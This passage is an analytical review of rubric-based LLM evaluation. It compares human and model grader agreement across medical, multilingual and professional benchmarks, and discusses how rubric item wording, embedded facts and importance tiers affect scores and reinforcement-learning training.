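The test of HealthBench's quality axes is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas added each item's axis, theme and category to their model of the verdicts, and the unexplained variance changed by only 0.12% (p = 0.83). It could hardly have changed, because the model already allowed each item its own pass rate, so this result is not strong evidence that the labels don't matter. An item's axis is the same in every case, so it can't explain why verdicts on the same item differ between cases. It can only account for some of the variance that the model had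 attributed to the items. The items' share fell from 15.8% to 14.1% with the axis alone, and to 10.5% with all three labels.

That analysis concerned how often responses pass. The study does not report disagreement rates by axis, so we can't tell from it whether physicians disagree more about communication than about accuracy. It does report disagreement rates by theme. The rate was highest for seeking context, at 30.0%, followed by emergency referrals at 25.8%. Hedging, which looks like a matter of judgment, had the lowest rate, 19.2%. These rates are not corrected for pass rates, so the order could change.

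### Disagreement that depends on the response

Physicians agreed about responses that were clearly good or bad and split over borderline ones. The disagreement rate was 1.9% where nearly all the verdicts on a response were "met" and 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is automatic, since graders who disagree necessarily produce an intermediate pass rate. But a weaker version remained when the researchers left out the case they were predicting.

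This limits what any label on an item can predict. The egg rubric's clarity item is a judgment item, but two graders would probably agree about a response written entirely in equations or one that a child could follow. The label indicates that they might disagree about responses in between, and how often they disagree depends on which responses they see.

The text of a case did not predict disagreement well either. Borgohain and Mariathas tried simple features, such as the length of the response and the number of qualifying words. They measured how often the prediction ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one, so guessing would score 50%. The simple features scored 58%. A numerical representation of the full conversation, response and item scored 48.5%, no better than guessing.

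There is some evidence that physicians hold different standards for particular items. When the researchers' model allowed each physician to be stricter on some items than on others, these differences accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the items. A physician might, for example, be lenient about hedging but strict about referrals. Some disagreement may also arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently, but this dataset can't show that because no physician graded the same case twice. In an earlier study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined samples with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

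### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The clearest predictor of disagreement was a label on the conversation, not on the rubric item. In a separate process, groups of physicians had marked whether a conversation involved uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
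| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Resolvable uncertainty includes missing context and ambiguous phrasing. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back and mentions no other conditions. One physician might picture a healthy adult and pass a simple "yes", while another might consider kidney disease and fail it. In a separate set of 3,230 cases, the disagreement rate was 35.3% where physicians had judged the context insufficient and 25.8% where they had judged it sufficient.

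More surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, possibly because physicians can agree that the evidence is mixed and then easily see whether a response includes that caveat. The three groups in the table average 19.2%, the rate for the hedging theme, so the comparison probably covers only conversations chosen to test hedging. Ambiguity might matter more for items that require a particular treatment.

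The difference between 13% and 28% could also come from different pass rates, which the study does not report for each group. If physicians passed 88% of responses where there was no uncertainty and 67% where information was missing, kappa would be about 0.37 in both groups. The comparison also does not control for which items the physicians applied. Even so, if the raw rates are right, an organiser with a limited budget would find more disputes by adding graders to conversations with missing information than to items with normative wording.

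### Limits of the HealthBench result

The study is weak evidence against labelling items by kind of check, because its items are too few and too similar. The 34 standard items have only 30 distinct wordings, and the language models classified 70% of the requirements in them as normative. A dataset with so few factual items provides little evidence about whether physicians agree more on factual items.

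The 34 standard items are also a tiny part of HealthBench. Many of the other items state exactly what the response should contain, such as "Mentions fluid resuscitation". A presence check should produce the most agreement on these items, but the study has no verdicts on them.

The number of graders is another limit. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two, and a disagreement between two physicians doesn't show whether one of them carelessly misread the response or the profession is evenly split.

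The null result shows that, among broad evaluative items, a rough measure of normative wording poorly predicts which cases graders will disagree about. It can't show that graders disagree equally about presence checks, truth checks and judgment items, because nobody had labelled the items that way and most of them probably belong to one kind.

### Objective and subjective rubrics in Indian languages

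*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found more support for the distinction. It used a dataset in which three people had independently graded 1,182 answers on three fixed rubrics. The answers were in eight Indian languages and covered health, finance and everyday life. The researchers class task quality as objective because it concerns task requirements with a verifiable answer, and the other two rubrics, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (unsupported content), as subjective.

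The table gives kappa between the human graders, counting near misses as partial agreement. The other columns give correlations, where 1 means two graders' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rubric | Kappa between people | Correlation between people | Correlation between judges and people | Correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (objective) | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 |
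| Linguistic acceptability (subjective) | 0.355 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations (subjective) | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 |

People agreed more on the objective rubric, task quality, than on the two subjective ones, and the three rubrics ranked in the same order in all three subject areas. Task quality had the highest agreement in only five of the eight languages, and in Odia it had the lowest. The Odia result may be due to chance, since there were only 60 answers in that language.

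The hallucinations rubric doesn't fit the label well. Whether an answer contains an invented fact is a factual question, and Abdoli and colleagues call invented facts the most objective kind of error. Yet people agreed about them no more than about whether the language sounded natural. Graders who know different things will catch different errors, so the low agreement suggests that people can struggle to grade a factual item consistently when it doesn't supply the facts. The comparison with task quality is inexact because the hallucinations rubric has two levels and task quality has three.

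The judges' results show that running the agreement test with language models alone can be misleading. On the subjective rubrics, the five judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% of the human level for linguistic acceptability, 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality. A researcher who looked only at agreement between judges would conclude that they were as reliable as people on all three rubrics.

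Larger panels of judges did not solve this. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each panel's average score with the average of two people, and did the same for the third person:

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

These are approximate correlations, converted from the angles that the researchers report. On task quality, two judges were enough to match one person. On the other rubrics, the researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not match one person, because averaging removes the judges' individual errors but not the errors they share.

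The evidence for a difference between objective and subjective rubrics still rests on only one objective rubric. The researchers class all four rubrics in a second dataset, of community health questions, as subjective, including accuracy, which covers only whether the information seems trustworthy. Judges' agreement with people was close to zero on all four, with kappas of 0.030 for clarity, 0.062 for accuracy and up to 0.071 for completeness. The researchers could not measure agreement between people in this dataset because it does not identify individual graders.

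### Questions and items are different things to label

Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate the two labels with eight questions. The objective examples include which documents a person needs to open a bank account and how a debit card differs from a credit card. All five judges and all three people gave full marks on the bank account question. In one subjective example, a user asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money before seeing patients. The judges favoured detailed instructions. People also wanted the answer to recognise that the user might fear retaliation and would still depend on the centre.

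The researchers chose these examples by hand as illustrations. The examples are also useful because they sort questions rather than rubric items, and a question's label may not fit all its items. Graders would probably apply "Acknowledges that the user may fear retaliation" consistently under the complaint question, but they might well disagree about "Explains the difference clearly" under the question about cards. If a researcher labels every item under the complaint question subjective, the test will mix presence checks with judgment items and could miss a real difference between them.

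### Cultural and linguistic prompts in Arabic

The Arabic benchmark has objectivity labels on its items, but its published results compare two kinds of prompt. Cultural prompts concern customs and shared knowledge, and linguistic ones concern features such as word forms and grammar. Abdoli and colleagues had five judges grade 302 responses that native speakers had already graded, producing 1,307 evaluations. They measured how far each judge's score was from the human score, on average, in percentage points:

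| Judge | Cultural prompts | Linguistic prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 | 4.8 |

All five judges deviated more on cultural prompts. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit items, which require a native speaker's judgment. This is plausible, but they don't split the results by the objectivity or explicitness label. A cultural rubric can contain many explicit items, as the one about Iraqi banknotes does, so the comparison doesn't show which items caused the deviations.

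The measure also depends on the items' weights. In the banknote rubric, whose positive items total 37 points, one wrong verdict on a 10-point item would move the score by 27 percentage points, while one on a 4-point item would move it by 11. Judges could therefore make the same number of mistakes on both kinds of prompt and still deviate more on cultural ones, if those rubrics had larger weights or more penalties.

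Kappa also can't correct for chance agreement on the penalty items. The native speakers added a penalty item only after finding that error in the response, so the human verdict on these items is always "error present", and a judge can disagree only by missing the error. Kappa would be zero or undefined however well the judge did. Missing an error leaves the response with a higher score, which may help explain why four of the five judges scored responses higher than people did, by 2.0 to 6.6 points on average. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored them 1.1 points lower.

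Only one native speaker graded each response, so the benchmark doesn't measure agreement between people. If native speakers also disagree more about cultural questions, the judges may be no worse at these questions than another person would be.

An unplanned comparison hints that human graders' strictness may affect their verdicts on matters of judgment more than their verdicts on facts. Abdoli and colleagues found that the Iraqi graders were stricter than the Egyptian ones. Per response, the Iraqi graders recorded about 117 times as many cultural misattributions, such as giving a term the wrong local meaning, and about 39 times as many cases of ambiguous framing, but only 1.7 times as many invented facts. However, the two groups graded responses to different prompts, and models may be better at Egyptian Arabic.

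### Agreement by category in ProfBench and PRBench

ProfBench comes closer to testing whether the labels predict agreement, because Wang and colleagues report how well judges matched human verdicts on each type of item. Their measure gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, which reduces the effect of pass rates. A perfect match scores 100.

| Judge | Extraction | Reasoning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
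| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3 | 77.4 | 76.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with long reasoning | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 |

GPT-4.1, which answered immediately, did much worse on style than on extraction, while gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length, did slightly better on style. Style items could therefore seem the hardest or the easiest to grade, depending on the judge. The style scores are also imprecise because they probably rest on about 110 verdicts, given that the team used only half of the dataset and style items make up 3% of the whole.

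Scores varied more by subject than by type of item. With long reasoning, GPT-5 scored between 76.7 and 79.1 on the three types, but 90.2 on physics tasks and 68.2 on chemistry tasks. If a test compares labels without accounting for subject, an apparent difference between types of item could really be a difference between physics and chemistry.

Wang and colleagues had two more human experts regrade 1,127 cases and found a kappa of 0.912. They don't report kappa by item type, but a value this high makes it unlikely that experts often disagree on a large group of items. They could still often disagree on a small group, such as the style items, without lowering the overall figure much.

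Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade responses to 101 PRBench tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589, although the benchmark's rules require items that most readers would agree on. In a separate check, experts agreed with 93.9% of the rubric items. Experts can evidently accept that an item belongs in a rubric and still disagree about whether a response meets it. Two of the three judges tested, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.603 and 0.605.

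Kappa was roughly 0.37 for HealthBench's broad standard items, 0.59 for PRBench's items and 0.91 for ProfBench's, many of which state an exact figure or fact. We would expect this order if specific items produce more agreement, but the graders, subjects and responses also differed. Akyürek and colleagues could make a fairer comparison with their existing PRBench data, because two experts graded the same responses. They would first need to relabel the items by the kind of check each requires, since each item's existing category doesn't show this.

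## Items that look factual but depend on context

Graders can easily agree on an item that states an exact figure, but the figure may be right only for some users or only for a while. The item about a 150 mEq dose of bicarbonate has this problem, as do many items about prices, laws and local customs.

An instance-specific rubric is written for one prompt, so the prompt fixes some of the context. The bicarbonate question, for example, gives the man's weight but not the cause of his acidosis. An item depends on context when the prompt omits something that affects the answer, or when the relevant facts change after the author writes the item.

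### Five kinds of context

| The answer depends on | Example item | When the item gives the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Date | States that Plan A costs $20 a month | The company has changed its price |
| Place | Gives 192 as the number for an ambulance | The user is in Japan, where the number is 119 |
| Person | Recommends about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours | The patient's acidosis has a cause that calls for another treatment |
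| Purpose | Lists basic Spanish vocabulary | The user already reads economics articles in Spanish |
| Community knowledge | Gives a certain nickname for the 25,000-dinar note | Iraqis use a different name |

The best evidence is for items that depend on the country. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) examined how well HealthBench's 5,000 conversations suit Japan. Some items required a response to give a suicidal user an American or Russian hotline number. Another rewarded advising unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid cream, for psoriasis, although it is available only on prescription in Japan.

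In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations, with 1,022 items, for Japan. They replaced American blood-pressure stages with those of the Japanese guideline, and one type of the blood thinner heparin with another. Sometimes they had to change an item's logic as well as the names in it. One Italian conversation about cough syrup had an item that penalised a statement about the product's ingredients. That statement was true of the Japanese product, so changing only the drug's name would have made the item penalise a true statement.

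The researchers then graded the same responses with the adapted items and with a plain machine translation. Verdicts differed on 17.7% of the items whose text had changed. Since 7.3% of verdicts change when a judge grades the same items again, the new text probably accounts for about 10 percentage points. The doctors also repaired unclear wording, so not all of this effect is due to differences between places. The ranking of 18 models changed little, with a Kendall's tau (rank correlation) of 0.817, meaning about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped order. A benchmark can therefore rank models fairly well while giving many wrong verdicts on local facts.

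Community knowledge is harder to look up than a guideline. In the Arabic benchmark's banknote rubric, the expected nicknames come from the notes' colours, red for 25,000 dinars and green for 10,000. One model's answer was a word that means 250 dinars. An Iraqi would notice the mistake at once, but a grader from elsewhere has no official list to consult. Abdoli and colleagues had a single native speaker write the items and grade each response, so if usage varies between cities or generations, responses are graded against that one speaker's usage.

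### Writing the fact into the item

The most common remedy is for the item writer to find the answer and put it in the item. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) recommend this so that the judge "verifies instead of recalling". They built a set of prompts that each have many requirements, and experts wrote 10 to 40 items for each prompt. LifeSearch's table of rules for item writers gives the same advice.

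Abdoli and colleagues include this advice in their six principles for rubric authors. Four of the principles are structural and require the items to cover everything that matters, suffice to grade any response, not overlap, and test one thing each. The other two require each item to contain all the information a grader needs and be verifiable without a search.

Graders agree much more often when a rubric item states the fact they need, because they only have to check whether the response contains it. Suppose that graders who have to know the fact themselves are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Two of them will agree on 68% of verdicts. If the item states the fact and each grader applies it correctly 99% of the time, they will agree on 98%.

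But suppose authors also embed a wrong fact in 10% of items. Even if every verdict on those items is wrong, about 89% of all verdicts are right, compared with 80% for a single grader who isn't given the fact. But a panel of five independent graders would reach 94% without being given the fact, while adding graders doesn't help on items where the fact is wrong. The 98% agreement doesn't reveal those items either.

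A grader may not be able to notice a mistake in a rubric item. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for about 50,000 examples. One family of items tests "visual faithfulness", or whether the image supports what the response says. The judge sees the response and the item but not the image. If Gemini misread a bar on a chart as 42 when it was 47, the judge would reward responses that repeated the mistake and fail those that read the chart correctly.

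Tian and colleagues argue that short, self-contained items make the reward easier to audit. This is true when an item gives a value such as "42", which anyone can compare with the chart. An item that reflects a choice between several defensible answers is harder to audit, because it includes its writer's choice but not the alternatives or the reason.

Testing the item on a judge won't expose this kind of mistake either. In Mehta and colleagues' test, the rubric's author grades a response by hand and compares the verdict with the judge's, then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. This is a good way to find ambiguous wording, but suppose the author believes that water boils at 85 °C at 3,000 metres and writes that into the egg rubric. When the author changes a response from 85 °C to 90 °C, the judge's verdict flips from "met" to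 "not met", as the author expects. The item passes because the author and the judge rely on the same wrong figure.

### Fixing the date, unit and tolerance

A price in a rubric item can be right when the author writes it and wrong a month later. LifeSearch's authoring table therefore includes a date in one such item, which requires the response to state that a fictional Plan A costs $20 per month "as of 30 June 2026".

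Including a date in a rubric item helps only if the prompt specifies the same date. If a user asks in October what Plan A costs, the price in June is of little use. To avoid this mismatch, LifeSearch puts cut-off dates in its prompts where needed and tells agents to treat them as strict. However, the benchmark may then reward an agent for finding outdated information when a real user would prefer current information.

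In one task, the user asked for a profile of a GitHub software project as of 20 July 2026. The agent collected its figures on 21 August because GitHub's interface returned only current ones, and it disclosed the date. It reported 103,146 stars (a measure of popularity), while the rubric gave 99,065. The judge correctly failed the agent on an item that required all information to predate the cut-off. The agent failed because it didn't follow the prompt's time limit, even though its figures were accurate when it collected them.

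LifeSearch also filters out prompts that assume a recent event without describing it, such as "Why has X become more expensive recently?" The filter removes items that would soon be impossible to grade, but people do ask such questions, and the benchmark can't measure how well agents answer them.

Stating units and tolerances removes other ambiguities. If an item gives only "$20 per month", it is unclear whether "$240 a year" should pass. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting 80 to 120 words when a prompt asks for about 100. Graders will then agree to fail a 121-word summary, although few users would notice the extra word. The range still depends on a judgment about what "about" means, which the rubric writer has made once for all graders.

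### Accepting more than one answer

Some questions have several good answers whatever the date. If the answers are few and known, the rubric writer can list them all. In Abdoli and colleagues' example, an item about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should name the three winners and accept any of them.

A list of acceptable answers works badly if the rubric's author can't complete it, as with good restaurants in a large city. The wording "at least one of the following" can also let errors through. A response that names one correct winner and adds someone who won in another year still meets the item, so the author needs a second item to penalise wrong names.

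When a list would be too long, LifeSearch makes items about particular examples optional and assesses the quality of the comparison separately. But an optional item still carries weight. If a rubric has a total weight of 6 and an optional item worth 0.3 requires a particular restaurant, a response that recommends an equally good restaurant still loses 5% of the score. Making the item optional reduces the unfairness without removing it, and also reduces the credit for an example that is better than the others.

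When the right answer depends on information the user hasn't given, the item should accept conditional answers. Suppose someone asks what to do about a sore throat and mentions no other symptoms, and an item requires the response to recommend seeing a doctor. One response says, "If you have a high fever or trouble breathing, see a doctor; otherwise, rest and drink plenty." Some graders would pass this response, and others would fail it because the recommendation isn't definite. Rewording the item as "Recommends seeing a doctor, either outright or if the user has a high fever or trouble breathing" would settle the disagreement.

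Such items matter because physicians disagree more about conversations with missing information, as Borgohain and Mariathas found. But they take more work to write, because the author has to foresee the important conditions. They can also favour long responses that cover every possibility, when the user might prefer one short question about symptoms. Whether a question is a good response depends on the setting. In LifeSearch, for example, nobody answers the agents' questions, and two of the agents sometimes asked a question and stopped without producing a report.

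### Restating what the user wants

All these remedies work only if the rubric author has understood the request. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish but also fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. An author who takes the request at face value might write items that reward lists of beginner vocabulary. A grader could easily check those items, but responses that scored higher on them would help this user less.

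Mehta and colleagues therefore have rubric writers read several models' responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing any items. For the Spanish learner, the restatement might be "wants to discuss economics in more natural Spanish", which would lead to items about corrections to the summary or more precise economic terms.

Purpose can also determine what a word means. One item required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge failed one for the phrase "his heart". Both words begin with the same letter, but few readers of poetry would call that alliteration. The author revised the item to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, after which the judge's verdicts matched the author's.

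Restating the intent takes time, and the restatement is itself an interpretation. Another author might decide that the Spanish learner wants to practise grammar for an exam. The items would look equally factual either way, and a reader who saw only the items couldn't tell that the authors had understood the user differently. Publishing the restatement with the rubric would let readers see the difference, with little extra work. Mehta and colleagues found that training with their rubrics improved a model, but they haven't isolated how much restating the intent contributed.

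### Three rewrites of the dosing item

The original dosing item requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours, although other doses are also acceptable. Gunjal and colleagues told GPT-4o, which wrote the item, that the reference answer was "not necessarily exhaustive", but also that each item should state exactly what to look for.

The sources discussed with the full rubric suggest at least three alternatives:

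- **Range:** "Recommends 130 to 325 mEq over four to eight hours."
- **List:** "Recommends 130 to 325 mEq over four to eight hours, or advises against bicarbonate for now because the pH is above 7.0."
- **Conditional:** "Recommends 130 to 325 mEq over four to eight hours if the man has lost bicarbonate, for example through diarrhoea, and says that bicarbonate is controversial if acids such as lactate have built up."

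| Response | Original | Range | List | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mEq over four hours | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 260 mEq over four hours | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| 700 mEq over four hours | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| No bicarbonate for now, because the pH is above 7.0 | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 260 mEq over four hours if diarrhoea is the cause; controversial if lactate has built up | Not met | Unclear | Unclear | Met |

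Unlike the original, the range separates a defensible dose from a dangerous one. If the two responses meet every other item, the one recommending 260 mEq would score 1.0 instead of 0.81, while the one recommending 700 mEq would stay at 0.81. The author could then give the item more weight without punishing good answers. But the range comes from Pfizer's advice for less urgent cases, and a doctor could reasonably object that this man's acidosis is too severe for it to apply.

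The list of accepted answers also includes the view that this patient doesn't need bicarbonate yet. Checking a response against the list is still a presence check, because a grader can do it without medical knowledge. But whoever writes the list needs that knowledge to decide which minority views are respectable enough to include.

The conditional version fails three responses that a doctor could defend, so it would be a harsh test of whether a response gives an acceptable dose. It would suit an author who wants to test whether a model detects that the user never mentioned the cause. It also combines two requirements, which goes against Abdoli and colleagues' principle of one requirement per item. If the author splits them into separate items, a response that covers only diarrhoea earns partial credit.

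For this question the list seems the best of the three, though it would need to accept either answer "outright or depending on the cause" for the conditional response in the last row to pass too. An author could avoid choosing figures by writing "Recommends a dose that suits this patient", but then every grader would have to be a doctor, and they would probably disagree about the dose.

### Adding examples and elaboration

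Authors can also add examples to an item to show what would satisfy it, without requiring any of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on ResearchRubrics by adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. They also had a language model rewrite the items with further qualifiers and examples. The table shows how well a judge's verdicts matched those of human experts, on a scale (macro F1) that gives "met" and "not met" equal importance and where 1 is a perfect match:

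| Agent whose reports they graded | No examples | Short examples | Automatic rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Short examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.8 points on yes/no verdicts, and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when the judge could also answer "partially satisfied". Sharma and colleagues describe the yes/no gain as 3–4%, which is slightly higher than these figures. The smallest gain could be due to chance, but agreement rose in all six comparisons.

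Automatic rewriting lowered agreement far more than the examples raised it. Agreement fell by 19 to 22 points on yes/no verdicts and by 15 to 19 points with partial credit. A coin toss would score about 0.5, so the judge did little better than chance on the rewritten items. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting probably changed the items' meaning and emphasis.

A model might expand "Mentions side effects" into "Mentions common side effects, such as nausea and fatigue, and explains how to manage them". A response that only lists side effects meets the original item but not the new one. If the experts based their verdicts on the original wording, part of the fall in agreement came from the changed requirement rather than from the judge applying it less accurately. Either way, an author who has a model elaborate items should check that they still require the same thing.

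Short examples carry a milder version of this risk, because a judge may treat them as the only acceptable answers. In LifeSearch's GitHub task, one item required the response to distinguish two measures of a project's popularity, and gave 99,065 and about 813 as example values. The response gave 103,146 and 838, and the judge passed it, sensibly treating the item's numbers as illustrations. A stricter judge might have failed it. An author should state whether a particular figure is required or other figures are acceptable.

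### Guidelines or physicians' consensus

Someone has to choose the source for each medical fact in a rubric item. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion rather than version-controlled guidelines. Version control means recording which edition of a guideline an item relies on, so that someone can find and update every affected item when the guideline changes.

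*GAPS* (2025), another benchmark, points out that HealthBench doesn't formally link its items to the strength of the medical evidence or transparently explain why it weights one item above another. GAPS instead generates its items automatically from guidelines. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, notes that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China.

HealthBench's defenders can reply that its standard is physician consensus. *Medmarks* describes the accuracy axis as covering both factual correctness and "alignment with medical consensus", and several doctors validated each of HealthBench's standard items. Guidelines also leave much of a conversation uncovered. One may specify when a patient needs emergency care, but it's unlikely to settle how early in a message the warning should come, or whether to ask a worried parent another question first.

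This reply is fairly strong for the standard items and much weaker for the rest, which didn't go through the same validation. Having doctors from 60 countries makes the benchmark more varied, but it doesn't make an Italian doctor's item about cough syrup correct in Japan. For doses, thresholds and available drugs, a guideline that gives its date and covers the relevant region is better support than one doctor's opinion.

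*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows how such support could work. Its authors assembled about 40,000 documents and linked each item that makes a medical claim to a record of its source. Where relevant, the record includes the document's year and version, the exact passage, the region, the patients it applies to, the unit, and the certainty of the evidence.

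This still requires expert judgment. The collection includes professional consensus statements and textbooks as well as guidelines. The team ranked these sources using its own three-tier system, which it acknowledges is not a validated grading system. Guidelines can also conflict, and someone must decide which one applies to a user who hasn't given a location.

For the dosing item, a record like this would have shown whether any guideline supported 150 mEq and for which patients. If the author had used Pfizer's range instead, the record would have shown that the range was meant for less urgent cases. A reviewer could then have questioned the item before anyone used it to grade a response.

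## What the labels do to scores and training

Once a judge has graded the items, a developer can report a separate score for each label or use the labels to weight the items in a training reward. Rubrics as Rewards sets weights in a similar way, using importance tiers.

### One total, two profiles

Suppose a first-time buyer asks a model to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. The rubric has 10 points for factual items, such as stating that a fixed rate can't change during the agreed period, and 10 for judgment items, such as explaining the trade-off clearly to a beginner.

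| Response | Factual items | Judgment items | Total | Total from a stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/10 | 3/10 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| B | 3/10 | 9/10 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 9/20 = 0.45 |

A and B have equal totals, but A needs clearer writing and B needs more facts. The last column assumes a judge who gives a third fewer points on the judgment items. B loses more because most of its points depend on the judge's standard. A reader could see this from the separate scores but not from the total.

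Training usually uses only the total score. The methods in this section generally sample several responses to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If A and B were in the same group, training would not favor one over the other.

### Scores by tier and by explicitness

In ResearchRubrics, most failures on implicit requirements were on optional items, which was not the case in most other categories. Sharma and colleagues infer that research agents usually meet basic unstated expectations but miss the refinements that distinguish professional work. This is plausible, but the pattern could also arise because most implicit requirements are optional.

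The Chinese technology company Meituan has since used the same benchmark to compare its own research agent with three others. Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, gives these scores out of 100:

| Agent | Explicit requirements | Implicit requirements | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
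| Claude | 79.6 | 70.6 | 74.2 | 72.9 |
| LongCat | 87.0 | 79.5 | 66.3 | 79.8 |

All four agents did worse on implicit requirements, by 7 to 16 points. LongCat has the highest total but scored 8 points lower than ChatGPT on following instructions, so someone who needs a report in a strict format might prefer ChatGPT. The comparison is approximate because the number of graded tasks varied between agents.

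Neither of the first two columns measures factual accuracy, since these labels only record whether the user asked for something.

Scores by label also vary more than the total, because each rests on fewer items. The LongCat team tested whether it helps to have a model criticise and revise the agent's research plan before the agent writes. On a development subset of the benchmark, one round of revision raised the explicit score from 89.1 to 91.6 and lowered the implicit score from 87.1 to 82.8. The total fell only slightly, from 85.1 to 84.3. A second round brought the implicit score back up to 88.0, so the dip may well have been chance rather than a sign that revision makes the agent concentrate on what the user literally asked for.

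### Do importance tiers improve training?

Gunjal and colleagues tested the tiers by leaving parts of the rubrics out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The researchers then tested each version of the model on 1,000 other conversations, using HealthBench's own items:

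| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential items only | 34.9% |
| All items, with tiers | 37.2% |
| All items except pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All items, without tier labels | 38.8% |

They conclude that a broad rubric works better than essential items alone, and that weights and pitfalls make little difference. They suspect the pitfalls were too vague to be useful, because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make.

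The differences are small, and the paper reports no margins of error for them. If scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the standard error of a difference between two averages is up to 1.3 points, and random variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. Elsewhere in the paper, a setup that appears nearly identical scored 35.9% instead of 37.2%. The 1.6-point gap between training with and without tiers is therefore very weak evidence that tiers do harm, though it suggests that these tiers had no large benefit for this model.

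The case against using essential items alone is somewhat stronger, because the gap is larger and has an obvious explanation. HealthBench rewards completeness, but training only on essential items doesn't reward a model for including anything else.

The experiment can't show whether tiers are useful in general, because a model assigned them and an expert might have assigned them better. The overall score is also a poor test of tiers, because training with them could make a model omit emergency advice less often but still lower its total score if it also dropped many optional details. Checking this would require a separate test score for the most important items.

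*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses tiers more flexibly. It raises the weight of groups of items that the model often fails, but never lets a nice-to-have item outweigh a comparable must-have. It also rewrites unclear items during training. Removing both changes lowered a small model's accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest conversations by 3.2 points. Rewriting mattered more than reweighting on that benchmark, but less on questions about dental X-rays. Each version was trained only once.

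### Which items improve

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on prompts with detailed instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every item rose from 21 to 30. Scores improved most on items about style, phrasing and format, but the model still failed some items about content and facts. Responses became a third shorter, so padding doesn't explain the gain.

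The gain is uncertain. The researchers measured the validation score ten times during training and reported the highest. By the last measurement, the score had fallen to 0.629, well below where it started. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance.

Still, format might improve faster than facts because this kind of training can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. The researchers sampled a group of eight responses to each prompt. If a model uses the requested format 30% of the time, at least one response will have it in 94% of groups. If the model knows a fact poorly and states it only 1% of the time, the fact will appear in 8% of groups. In the other groups, the rubric item for that fact has no effect on what the model learns.

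Rao and Callison-Burch found something similar when they changed a model's instructions instead of training it. The model reviewed scientific papers, and they rewrote its instructions based on the rubric items it failed. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but it still invented details in 40–60% of its reviews.

Style doesn't always improve most, however. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. They had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items by what the judge must check, and measured the share of points that responses earned before and after training:

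| What the item requires | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating certain facts or covering certain topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Good style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
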